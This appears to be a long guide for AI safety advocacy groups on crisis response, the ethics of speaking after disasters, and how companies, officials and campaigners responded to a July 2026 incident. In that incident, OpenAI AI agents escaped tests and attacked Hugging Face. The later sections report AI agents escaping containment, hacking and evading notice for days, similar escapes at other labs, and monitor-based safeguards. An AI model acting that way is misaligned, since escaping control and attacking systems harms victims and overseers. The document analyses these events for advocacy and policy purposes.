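| **First week** | Do we protest? | Director and lead organizer | Marshals, code of conduct, knowledge of permit rules | People are still in danger, or the cause is unclear |
| **First month** | Which proposals do we oppose? | Policy lead | Written list of unacceptable clauses | Nobody has published a text |
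| **Following year** | Do we continue, change or drop the demand? | Director and board | Budget, calendar of votes and deadlines | An official investigation is about to report |

### The first 72 hours

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Before anyone drafts a statement, the duty officer should find out who says AI was involved and how they know. The communications lead can then fill in the prepared explanation, leave out anything unconfirmed, and apply the group's rules on speaking about victims.

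Chapman could safely speak within two hours because the changes he asked for did not depend on who the gunman was, and his coalition had wanted them for years. AI campaigners will often know less, so a group should restart the runbook whenever a major fact comes out. When OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and again when the investigators' findings came out on August 26, a group would have needed to issue a new statement, call validators again and check that its demand still made sense.

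Validators also need time to read the evidence, so the communications lead should send it with the first message.

### The first week

The Australian coalition's demands varied from one statement to the next. Chapman's statement on Sunday made four demands, and an article by Peters on Tuesday made three. The pledge on Friday also made four but left out the ban on semi-automatic weapons. Only national registration appeared clearly in all three. This did no obvious harm, because the ministers adopted the ban anyway, but a less determined government could have chosen the list that was easiest to meet.

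An AI advocacy group would be safer making one demand that somebody has the power to grant soon. A group that wants a pause in AI development could ask the government to make the developer suspend the system involved and preserve its records, while saying openly that it wants a wider halt. If the staff can't agree on a demand within a day, the director should choose it alone.

The policy lead should first call legislative staff who already know the group. gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and cites the three-page Treasury text behind the American bank rescue of 2008. The Treasury was already part of the government, and gabsherm acknowledges that the successful proposals in all the examples came through relationships inside government. Outsiders can still plan the order of their meetings, as the Australians did when they saw the opposition leader before the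 premier.

A protest is most useful when it puts pressure on someone who is about to make a decision. The coalition planned to tell the crowd on May 4 which politicians supported its demands, which gave both leaders a reason to sign the day before. If no decision is pending and the group has no demand, it could hold a vigil or wait.

### The first month

According to Chapman, shock and anger after a disaster usually give way to condolences and talk of remedies, and then politicians refer the matter to a committee. By the time the committee reports, the public is less angry and opponents of change have had months to lobby.

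Another inquiry into guns in Australia would mostly have repeated earlier ones. After an AI incident, however, an inquiry may be the only way to see a company's records, so campaigners should not automatically oppose one. They can ask for a deadline, the power to demand documents, and a temporary restriction until the inquiry reports.

They also have to deal with proposals that sound tough but would do little. On May 2 Carr offered to give the federal government his state's powers over guns. The offer would have led to national laws only if every other state did the same, which was very unlikely. The coalition called it buck-passing, but still worked with Carr to get his signature on the pledge.

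AI safety advocates disagree about which responses would be harmful. Some fear that a government would restrict the release of AI systems but not their training, so outsiders would know less about the most dangerous ones. Others reply that such restrictions would reduce investment and so slow training too. Politicians might also respond to a wave of AI-assisted hacking by banning some open-weight models and then consider the problem solved. A group is unlikely to settle these arguments in the week a bill appears, which is another reason to have its list of unacceptable clauses ready.

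### The following year

The May 10 agreement was only a promise, because each state and territory had to pass its own law. Australian governments eventually bought back about 640,000 guns. But by March 1998, according to Chapman, every state had departed from the agreement in some way. For example, the agreement set a minimum age of 18 for a shooting license, but some states gave permits to children as young as 11. Howard could not change state laws, so he restricted imports of some of the guns that states were making easier to own.

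One person in an AI group should keep following the chosen measure after the press loses interest, through amendments, votes and the agency's detailed rules. That person should also compare each new version with the original demand, because a single vague phrase caused trouble in New South Wales within five weeks.

Staff also have to be able to keep working for that long. At the height of the gun debate, Peters often worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and colleagues had to remind her to eat and sleep. The US Digital Service (USDS, 2026) tells teams in its crisis playbook to protect themselves and to set up repeatable processes quickly. For a campaign group, this could mean a rota in which nobody answers the night phone two nights in a row, and a short written handover at the end of each shift.

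### Testing whether the runbook works

Chatham House recommends scenario exercises and thinks civil society organizations can play a key role in them. Its advice is mainly for governments and companies, and it doesn't say what a campaign group must do to pass an exercise. The pass marks suggested below are a starting point, and a group should adjust them to its size.

A basic exercise might take eight people four hours. A facilitator with no other role releases news at set times, and the July 2026 incident can serve as the script. Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, and a reporter calls 20 minutes later. Then OpenAI admits responsibility, a legislator publishes a bill with one bad clause, and investigators correct the earlier account of the agents' motive. After the first hour, the facilitator tells the lead spokesperson to switch off their phone and leave the room.

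A separate exercise should use an incident that does not fit the plan, and the group passes if it doesn't blame AI. One example is the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in July 2024. A nervous campaigner might have mistaken it for an AI attack in the first hour or so.

Every message should include the word "exercise", because a leaked draft about an imaginary disaster could start the kind of rumor that followed the Johns Hopkins pandemic exercise.

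| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| **Call-out on a Sunday** | The duty officer answers within 15 minutes and reaches a second person within 30 |
| **First statement** | Ready within two hours, with a source for every factual claim and no unfilled blanks |
| **Missing spokesperson** | The deputy records an interview within 30 minutes, without contacting the person who left |
| **Incident that does not fit** | No draft blames AI, and someone has listed the evidence that would change this |
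| **One demand** | Five people, asked separately, give the same answer |
| **Harmful bill** | Within an hour, the policy lead finds the bad clause and writes an amendment |
| **Correction** | Within an hour, staff have corrected every copy of the statement and told everyone who received it |

Someone outside the team should record the times, since people remember being faster than they were. Afterwards, the group should list what went wrong and assign a person and a date to each fix. Each item should be specific enough to check, such as "the deputy cannot log in to the website" rather than "communicate better". The group should repeat the failed tests within two months.

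Two such exercises a year would take 64 hours of staff time (8 × 4 × 2), plus preparation, and would fit the memo's advice to update the checklist twice a year. A group that passes shows it can respond quickly and accurately, but not that any legislator will listen. A group that fails the same test twice should simplify its plan. For example, if it can never get three people to approve a statement in two hours, it should let one person approve it.

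## Acting after harm without exploiting it

A group that can put out a statement within two hours of a disaster will eventually be accused of exploiting the victims. Critics may mean that the group spoke too soon, used victims without their consent, got the cause wrong, or made a demand that the event does not support. Any of these can be a real wrong, though critics can also use any of them as an easy way to shut down an argument.

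### Speaking too soon

On March 13, 2011, two days after the earthquake in Japan, opposition parties in Germany were already calling for German reactors to close. Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister and leader of the Free Democrats, objected that with more than 10,000 people dead in Japan, Germany's first reaction could not be a debate between parties "because we have state elections". The cabinet was not united on this. DW's *Nuclear debate* (2011) also quotes the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, as saying the basic question of whether anyone could guard against all dangers was open again.

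The next day, the government decided to review the safety of every German nuclear plant, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Miranda A. Schreurs appointed to "Ethikkommission für sichere Energieversorgung"* (2011) records that Westerwelle, who was also vice-chancellor, announced the review with Merkel. He had objected to a debate about German reactors about a day before his government changed its policy on them.

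He still had a point, because in the first days rescuers and public warnings need the airtime, and some families do not yet know whether their relatives are alive. Early information is also poor. Engineers did not get the cooling of the Fukushima reactors under control until the evening of March 15, so anyone who explained the accident on March 13 was partly guessing. Sarma and Wendland (2021), in *Ten Years of Fukushima Disinformation*, go further and argue that Merkel's cabinet decided to give up nuclear power before anyone had reliable information about the cause. Both favor nuclear power, but it is still useful to distinguish debating early from deciding early. If the facts turn out differently, a government can end a three-month moratorium much more easily than it can undo a permanent closure.

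The order of points in a statement also matters. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament commented on March 12, even earlier than the statement Westerwelle objected to. Its statement, *Tragic disaster in Japan raises concerns beyond the region* (2011), begins with condolences and a call for the European Union to send aid before turning to the nuclear industry's reassurances.

The complaint that it is too soon for debate becomes a way to prevent it when the person complaining opposes the policy and never says when debate could start. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency and a skeptic of climate science, said it was insensitive to Floridians to discuss climate change at that moment. Miami's Republican mayor, Tomás Regalado, said it was exactly the time to discuss it.

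Being early does not seem to have hurt the German Greens. Their success in Baden-Württemberg came two weeks after Westerwelle's remark, while the vote share of his party, the Free Democrats, halved to 5.3 percent. A week later, he announced that he would step down as party leader. Voters had other reasons to dislike the Free Democrats, so this is weak evidence that they approved of the Greens' timing, but there is little sign that they punished the Greens for it.

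### Using victims without their consent

In 2018 Mollie Tibbetts, a 20-year-old student, disappeared while running in Iowa. Police charged a farmworker with her murder. He was in the United States illegally, and politicians cited her death as a reason for stricter immigration laws. Her father, Rob Tibbetts, wrote in the *Des Moines Register* that she would have strongly opposed their views, and asked them to stop using her death to promote them.

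Even if everything the politicians said about how she died was true, they were wrong to make her a symbol of a cause she would have rejected, at a time when her family could hardly avoid the news. In September 2025, by contrast, parents told a US Senate subcommittee about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with AI chatbots. These parents had chosen to speak and knew what they wanted from the senators. A campaign group could properly have helped them with travel or legal advice, as long as it did not write their testimony.

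Relatives often disagree, so permission from one family does not cover another. Sometimes a group cannot ask everyone affected. For example, contacting the domestic violence victims whose records hackers stole in Mexico could put them in danger. The group can still describe what kind of records were stolen without using names, screenshots or any of the stolen files.

Companies and governments can misuse this complaint too, by citing victims' privacy to withhold records that the victims want published. The simplest answer is to ask the victims or their families. If they want the records released, a company can't credibly claim to be keeping the records secret for their sake.

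### Misstating the cause

On March 11, 2013, Claudia Roth, co-leader of the German Greens, posted on Facebook about the second anniversary of what she called the devastating nuclear disaster in Fukushima, and said that 16,000 people had died in the disaster in Japan. The earthquake and tsunami had killed them. Roth backed down after criticism, according to Wynia's Week's *Hoe de tsunami in Japan leidde tot de rampzalige sluiting* (2021), a Dutch translation of an article by the pro-nuclear writer Frank Hennig. Hennig quotes her fellow Green Jürgen Trittin as writing that 19,000 people had died in "the tsunami and the reactor disaster", a vaguer claim that could mislead readers in the same way.

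Hennig thinks German public broadcasters used such wording deliberately to influence opinion. Carelessness is at least as likely to explain some of it, because the error recurred long after Germany decided to close its reactors. According to Brussels Signal's *German state broadcaster lies about Fukushima deaths* (2026), the broadcasters made the error in 2017, in 2023 and again on the accident's 15th anniversary in March 2026.

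Japanese officials have attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, a worker with lung cancer, and Sarma and Wendland doubt even that one. The authorities also evacuated more than 150,000 people because of the accident, many of them old or ill, and Sarma and Wendland estimate that the evacuation killed between 1,000 and 1,600. An opponent of nuclear power could therefore have made a serious argument from the true figures. *Zwölf Jahre seit Reaktor-Katastrophe von Fukushima* (2023), by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion), came close. It distinguishes the people the tsunami killed from those who had to leave their homes because of the reactors.

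The mistake did Roth's career no visible harm. She became a vice-president of the Bundestag that October and later the federal government's commissioner for culture. It probably did more harm to her movement, because supporters of nuclear power were still citing it eight years later as evidence that the phase-out rested on a lie. Brussels Signal quotes the nuclear safety expert Rainer Moormann, who believes that many German plants would still be running if nobody had lied about tens of thousands of dead. His claim goes too far, because parliament passed the phase-out almost two years before Roth's post. The article also offers no evidence that Germans had confused the two death tolls when it mattered. Wolling and Arlt, in *Ein Erdbeben und seine (politischen) Folgen*, argue that the earthquake became a political event more because of what happened at the plant than because of the number of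 victims.

The same confusion can also lead people to understate harm. In June 2013 Sanae Takaichi, then policy chief of Japan's governing Liberal Democrats, argued for restarting reactors on the grounds that the Fukushima accident had not killed anyone. A local party official objected that Fukushima Prefecture had recognized more than 1,400 deaths related to the disaster, including suicides and deaths from the stress of evacuation. Takaichi withdrew the remark and apologized, according to RTTNews' *Japanese politician apologizes for remarks about Fukushima nuke victims*. The error did not end her career either, and she later became prime minister.

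In 2006 Greenpeace embarrassed itself without stating a false figure. It sent out a fact sheet opposing the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because President George W. Bush was visiting the area to promote nuclear energy. After mentioning the 20 years since Chernobyl, one sentence contained the placeholder "FILL IN ALARMIST AND ARMAGEDDONIST FACTOID HERE" where a number should have been. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported the mistake, and the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted the item. Greenpeace spokesman Steve Smith told the newspaper that a colleague had put the line in a draft as a joke and that someone had released the draft by mistake. The corrected version warned of plane crashes and meltdowns.

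Smith's explanation is believable, since few people would seriously write "armageddonist". But the joke matched what critics already suspected, and National Review spread the story. Reason Foundation's *Enviro alarmists reveal the truth* treated it as a glimpse of how the group really worked. There are no public figures on any donations or members Greenpeace lost as a result. It did lose the argument about Limerick that day, because reporters wrote about the blank.

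A prepared explanation with blanks for the facts carries the same risk. A blank marked "number of deaths, with source" is safe because the writer can fill in zero. If the sentence around it no longer makes sense when the number is small, the writer has drawn the conclusion before seeing the evidence and should rewrite the sentence.

Companies can also abuse this complaint. A company that holds the only records can call every outside account premature, or focus on one error, such as an inflated death toll, to avoid discussing harm that did occur. Roth was wrong about the Fukushima death toll, for example, but the evacuation did displace people.

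### Making a demand the event does not support

The hackers in Mexico used AI models that were already on sale, so a ban on training more powerful models would not have stopped them. A pause group that responded to the theft by demanding only a pause would be using the victims to promote a different cause. A rule requiring developers to detect and cut off hackers' use of their models would have been relevant to the theft.

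Critics go too far if they accept only measures that would have prevented the incident, because lawmakers would then prepare only for a repeat of it. The 1962 drug law's requirement that drugs be shown to work was largely irrelevant to thalidomide, but many people would still call it an improvement. An incident can also reveal a wider weakness. After an AI system escapes from one company's test, it is reasonable to ask about other companies' tests.

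When a pause group responds to an incident and also calls for a halt, the fair approach is to keep the two arguments separate. The group should say that its reasons for a halt do not depend on the incident, and give separate evidence for them.

### What is known about backlash

There is little good evidence on how people react to the "politicizing" of a tragedy, and the closest studies measure something else. A direct test would show people the same demand from an advocacy group one day and one month after a real disaster, and measure their support for the demand and their trust in the group.

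After several mass shootings, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether such events reflect broader problems in society or are the isolated acts of troubled individuals. After the shooting in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012, 24 percent chose broader problems. Five months later, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, 47 percent did, in a poll of about 750 adults. The public's willingness to draw a general lesson varies a lot between events that seem similar. The poll did not measure whether people thought politicians had spoken too soon.

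In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Chapman and Brian Lickel (2016), 211 people read about a famine caused by drought. One version blamed climate change for the drought and the other did not mention it. Among people who doubted climate change, those who read the first version found more reasons not to help the victims. This is one small study of a distant famine, but it suggests that victims may get less help when a disaster is blamed on a contested cause.

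Legislatures continue to make policy after a tragedy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the following year by 15 percent. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, more laws loosening gun restrictions passed. If a group stays quiet out of respect, its opponents may still push for the policies they want.

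The German and American cases in this section are weak evidence of how much early criticism harms the group that makes it, because each is a single event and nobody measured what would have happened otherwise. They suggest that accurate early criticism does the group little harm and that embarrassing errors are remembered for years, though people are also more likely to write about famous errors.

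### When the movement is implicated

On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a suspect, and some people online called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and described the suspect's connection to the group.

He had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and had not taken part in any campaigns or events. After the attack, the group banned him. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as was standard after a ban, until others realized that investigators might need them.

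Much of this is a good model. The message count let readers judge how close the connection was, and PauseAI volunteered two facts that looked bad, the warning and the deletions. If a reporter had discovered the deletions first, they would have looked like a cover-up. But PauseAI should have said how many messages the moderator had removed and whether it had recovered them.

The rest of the statement is weaker. In it, PauseAI explains why it exists, says that most people already want a pause, and argues that without peaceful movements, isolated, desperate people would act alone. That last claim may be true in general, but if the suspect was the attacker, two years in PauseAI's server had not stopped him. A pause in AI development also would not have protected Altman's family that night, so the statement fails the relevance test a group should apply to itself after any other incident.

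PauseAI also accused a handful of commentators of opportunism for using the attack to portray AI safety campaigners as dangerous. Calling the suspect an activist was inaccurate, but it is fair to ask whether warnings of human extinction might lead an unstable person to violence. Campaigners who expect companies to take responsibility for the effects of their products will have to answer that question, even if no single message can be blamed.

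They had some warning that such a crisis could happen. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an earlier lockdown of OpenAI's San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence then too. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that confrontation can draw attention to a cause, but that violence can leave a whole movement feeling "tarnished".

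Experimental evidence supports her view on violence. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2018) gave about 800 people accounts of a confrontation between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the account described the anti-racists as violent, support for them fell and support for the white nationalists rose. In that study the group itself was violent, whereas PauseAI had to worry that the public would count a man who had sent 34 chat messages as a member, so the details were worth publishing. The attack's effect on PauseAI's support is unknown. PauseAI was still attracting volunteers in June, but there is no figure from before the attack to compare with.

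A group can prepare for this kind of crisis in an afternoon. Its moderators need instructions to stop all deletions, including automatic ones, and to save the suspect's messages and their own notes before they ban anyone. Someone should then contact the police. A federation like PauseAI also has to check with every national branch before it can say that the suspect attended no events. If that will take two days, the first statement should list the branches that have answered. The first statement should not mention the group's policy aims.

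### Working rules

The group names a victim, shows their picture or tells their story only with permission from the victim or their closest relatives, and they can withdraw it later. Staff should ask through a lawyer, a victims' organization or someone the family knows, and never in the first days after the incident. As a result, the group's statements will sometimes be less vivid than those of rival groups.

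**Corrections.** Roth's error appeared on her own Facebook page, so the policy has to cover leaders' personal accounts as well as press releases. Whoever made the mistake should correct it in the same place and tell anyone known to have repeated it. *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), co-written by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, found that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet that published them. A group should still correct its errors so that people aren't left misinformed, but it may lose some trust by doing so.

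A group could reasonably start by banning fundraising that mentions the incident for seven days. It would also need to stop emails and advertisements scheduled before the incident, because an automatic appeal can arrive while people are still missing. Waiting may mean giving up a lot of money, as the ACLU's record fundraising weekend in 2017 shows. But the ACLU was going to court for the people harmed, and few AI groups will be helping victims that directly.

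The American Red Cross raised more than $500 million for a fund set up after the September 11 attacks, then planned to keep a large part of it for other needs. Donors and members of Congress were furious, and the Red Cross reversed the plan in November 2001. Groups that raise money after an AI incident should tell donors whether it will go to victims or to a campaign. They should also refuse any donor's offer to pay only if a disaster happens, because it would give them a financial interest in one.

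Before publishing a demand, the group should check that it is relevant to the incident by having someone complete the sentence "If this had been in force last month, then ..." If nobody can do so honestly, the group needs a different demand for this incident.

An advocacy group must never cause an AI incident, help anyone else cause one, or welcome one. That rules out staging an escape on a live system to prove a point. A group that learns of a dangerous flaw must tell the people who can fix it, even if a public failure would help the campaign more. The rule holds even when a small harm might prevent a large one, because a group in the middle of a campaign is badly placed to judge that trade-off, and people would stop trusting its warnings if it were caught.

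Elmore writes, "I will never hope for a disaster." Staff should keep to that in private messages too. On September 11, 2001, while the attacks were still on television, the British government adviser Jo Moore emailed colleagues that it was a very good day to release anything they wanted to bury. The email leaked a month later. She apologized and kept her job, but resigned the following February after another row over burying bad news.

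## How AI safety groups fared after the July 2026 incident

In December 2026, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, companies, officials and campaigners were still responding to it. Their responses are the best test so far of what AI safety groups had prepared, although people outside those groups led many of the responses.

The table lists a response as prepared if its text, main argument or governing policy existed before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and as improvised if it was put together afterwards.

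| Date | Response | Who led it | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 16** | Disclosure of the attack, with a case for open models | Hugging Face | Argument prepared, facts new |
| **July 22** | Comments to the press on the mood in Washington | ControlAI | Unknown |
| **July 23** | AI Kill Switch Act | Two House members | Prepared |
| **July 24** | Letter defending open-weight models | Nvidia and other companies | Unknown; prompted by another dispute |
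| **July 27** | Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | Improvised |
| **July 28** | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | AI company employees, two nonprofits | Unknown, probably begun earlier |
| **By July 29** | Suspension of some AI training | OpenAI | Partly prepared, in company policy |
| **July 31** | Letter to Congress | Public Citizen | Improvised text, existing allies |
| **August 3** | Letter to OpenAI | 15 state attorneys general | Improvised |
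| **August 10** | Letter to three chief executives | Senator Sanders | Improvised |
| **August 26** | Outside report on the attack | METR, Redwood Research | Improvised by existing experts |
| **September 3** | Plan to ban superintelligence | Sanders, Representative Casar | Unknown |
| **October 20** | National walkout | Irreplaceable and partners | Unknown |
| **November 14 to December 5** | Street protests, including two in London | Campaign groups | Unknown |
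| **November 16** | Lawsuit against OpenAI | California's attorney general | Improvised, after an investigation |

### The groups' first week

Fortune quoted Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, the day after OpenAI's admission. A day later, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicly supported the AI Kill Switch Act. They could respond that quickly because two legislators already had the bill's text ready.

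PauseAI does not appear in the four early news reports counted in an earlier section, among the supporters quoted in the bill's announcement, or on Public Citizen's letter to Congress. It may have been doing less visible work, such as emailing politicians. The clearest response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came just after the first week, when its president, Nate Soares, criticized a letter by AI company employees.

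Smaller organizations with a regular audience could also respond quickly. The Czech newsletter Pozastavení nad AI put out a special issue on the escape, then a follow-up when Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken a week to notice (*Model utekl. A firma si toho týden nevšimla*).

Campaigners asked OpenAI for facts that week, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details too. On July 24, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date.

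### "Pacing the Frontier"

The most prominent response came from employees of leading AI companies. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 of them published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

The employees wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

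akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By September 1, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* put the total at nearly 1,400, so about four fifths of those people had signed on the first day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

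Almost a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, according to an early count based on the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. That was about three times the share at OpenAI and five times the share at Google DeepMind.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced this count and called the letter the most important open letter in years. He thought the wording was clever because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. The word "pacing" also avoided the history of the word "pause".

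The signatories disagreed about pacing. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that companies design the pacing mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. But Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought coordinating to slow down was necessary for survival.

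Soares objected mainly to this vagueness. The letter referred to buying time to "address emerging risks", and he suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant the possible end of humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help against machines that could improve themselves. His description of the letter is fair, but far fewer people who run AI companies would have signed a text that satisfied him.

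It is unclear when the drafting began. The letter doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack, and on June 4 Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Getting staff and executives at rival companies to agree on a text usually takes more than a week, but the letter is only a few paragraphs long, and people can sign a web page in minutes. Most likely, somebody began work on it before the attack, and the attack persuaded more people to sign.

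The companies also took an active part in the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told journalists his company had helped shape the letter's wording. This supports part of the rumor that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter, but not the claim that the nonprofits were only a front. A neutral organizer was still useful, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could face antitrust problems.

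### What the Stop the AI Race marches wanted

Protesters in Michael Trazzi's Stop the AI Race marches had been going to the headquarters of major AI companies to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if everyone else did. One march took place in San Francisco on July 11, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

Astral Codex Ten found the marches slightly surreal, because executives had often said something like this informally without following it up. A formal promise would still be worth having, and a small model shows why. The payoffs are invented. Suppose that a company gets 3 if it and its rivals all pause, 1 if they all race, and 0 if it pauses alone. If it races while its rivals pause, it gets 2. When the company thinks its rivals will pause with probability *p*, pausing is better if

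3*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.5.

A believable promise from its rivals could raise *p* above one half. But if the payoff for racing alone were 4 instead of 2, racing would be better by 1 whatever the rivals promised. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, and the companies would need an outside authority to enforce a pause. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, read the employees' letter as a sign that the American companies may be in the first situation. He thought China was the harder problem because nobody knew whether Chinese companies felt the same way.

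The letter endorsed tools for a coordinated slowdown, but no company promised to use them, so it did not meet Trazzi's demand. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some state legislators did take up the protesters' idea. On September 3, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework, in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

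### Opponents were ready too

Supporters of open-weight AI had a message on the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July 21 announcement that the attack proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders.

Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared a letter supporting open-weight models in his first post on X. More than 50 companies signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Perrigo reports that the signers included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and that OpenAI and Google signed after publication.

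The letter was mainly about an existing dispute over Chinese open-weight models. The White House was considering restricting them, and officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The signatories could use the attack as a new example in that dispute, much as German campaigners after Fukushima used offices and buses from an earlier fight.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 members that Nvidia launched on July 27, was a more direct response to the incident. Platformer saw it mostly as a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools. That is probably right, but the members had a real grievance, because restrictions on American models had made it harder for the victim to investigate.

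The argument reached the Senate within weeks. In an August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators used a loss of control over AI to argue for making AI more available. They cited Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model as evidence that sudden government restrictions and overcautious American models could drive customers to China.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that several companies supported both open models and pacing. The two positions are compatible as long as open models are well behind the best ones, but they conflict once an open model is dangerous, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. According to Willison, it published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever sought a ban on such models but asking for a crackdown on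 copying.

### Letters from campaigners and officials

Ten days after OpenAI's admission, Public Citizen sent a letter urging Congress to investigate immediately (*Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). More than 40 organizations, including FLI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed it, along with ten individuals, most of them academics. The signers also wanted Congress to consider stronger safeguards and independent oversight, and to let states adopt tougher rules of their own.

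So did Stand.earth, Black Voters Matter Fund, the National Association of Voice Actors and many local climate groups. Few of them specialize in AI, so Public Citizen evidently drew on a network it had built for other campaigns. The text looks rushed. Its response to the Nvidia alliance, then four days old, is a sentence so garbled that it nearly reverses the intended meaning. It also uses the name "GTIG cyber campaign" for the Chinese hacking operation that used Claude, apparently because someone confused GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the hackers, with the initials of a Google security team. Neither error seems to have caused trouble, though a second reader would have caught both.

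Fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, made firmer demands in an August 3 letter to Altman on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions and about staff who had asked for more safeguards. They also told it to protect whistleblowers, and to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely.

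These officials had no special expertise in AI, but they could threaten to enforce consumer protection and privacy laws. Their letter repeated the early claim that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, which turned out to be mostly wrong. The error did not weaken the letter, because none of its demands depended on why the agents acted. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

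Senator Bernie Sanders made the biggest demand, a pause in AI development. In an August 10 letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) cited the attack, similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, and news that AI had created new viruses. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) quotes his appeal to the executives to "stand by your words." He warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not. The appeal was effective partly because Sanders could quote the executives' own recent statements, whether or not they had meant a pause.

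On the same day, House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with AI chief executives, in a letter from Representative Casar's office (2026). Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the issue cut across party lines, since Sanders and the right-wing activist Steve Bannon both already opposed data centers.

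### OpenAI's training pause

The closest thing to a halt was a partial pause at OpenAI. On August 18 the company said it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks after the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

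OpenAI also introduced new safeguards, which it expected to increase the computing needed for some kinds of training by an average of 20 percent. Automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must stop the run. During the July attack, by contrast, agents had been active for days.

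The company said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model it said had no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own policy. That policy, last updated in April 2025, committed the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Within days of the admission, outside experts had begun saying that the models in the attack met the same threshold. The company's own commitment therefore gave outsiders a more precise question to ask than most political pledges do.

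The letters cannot have caused the two-week pause, because Altman had mentioned it in a podcast interview by July 29, before Public Citizen, the attorneys general or Sanders had written. Public pressure may have affected how long the largest runs stayed on hold, but OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, including the risk of another attack.

### California's lawsuit

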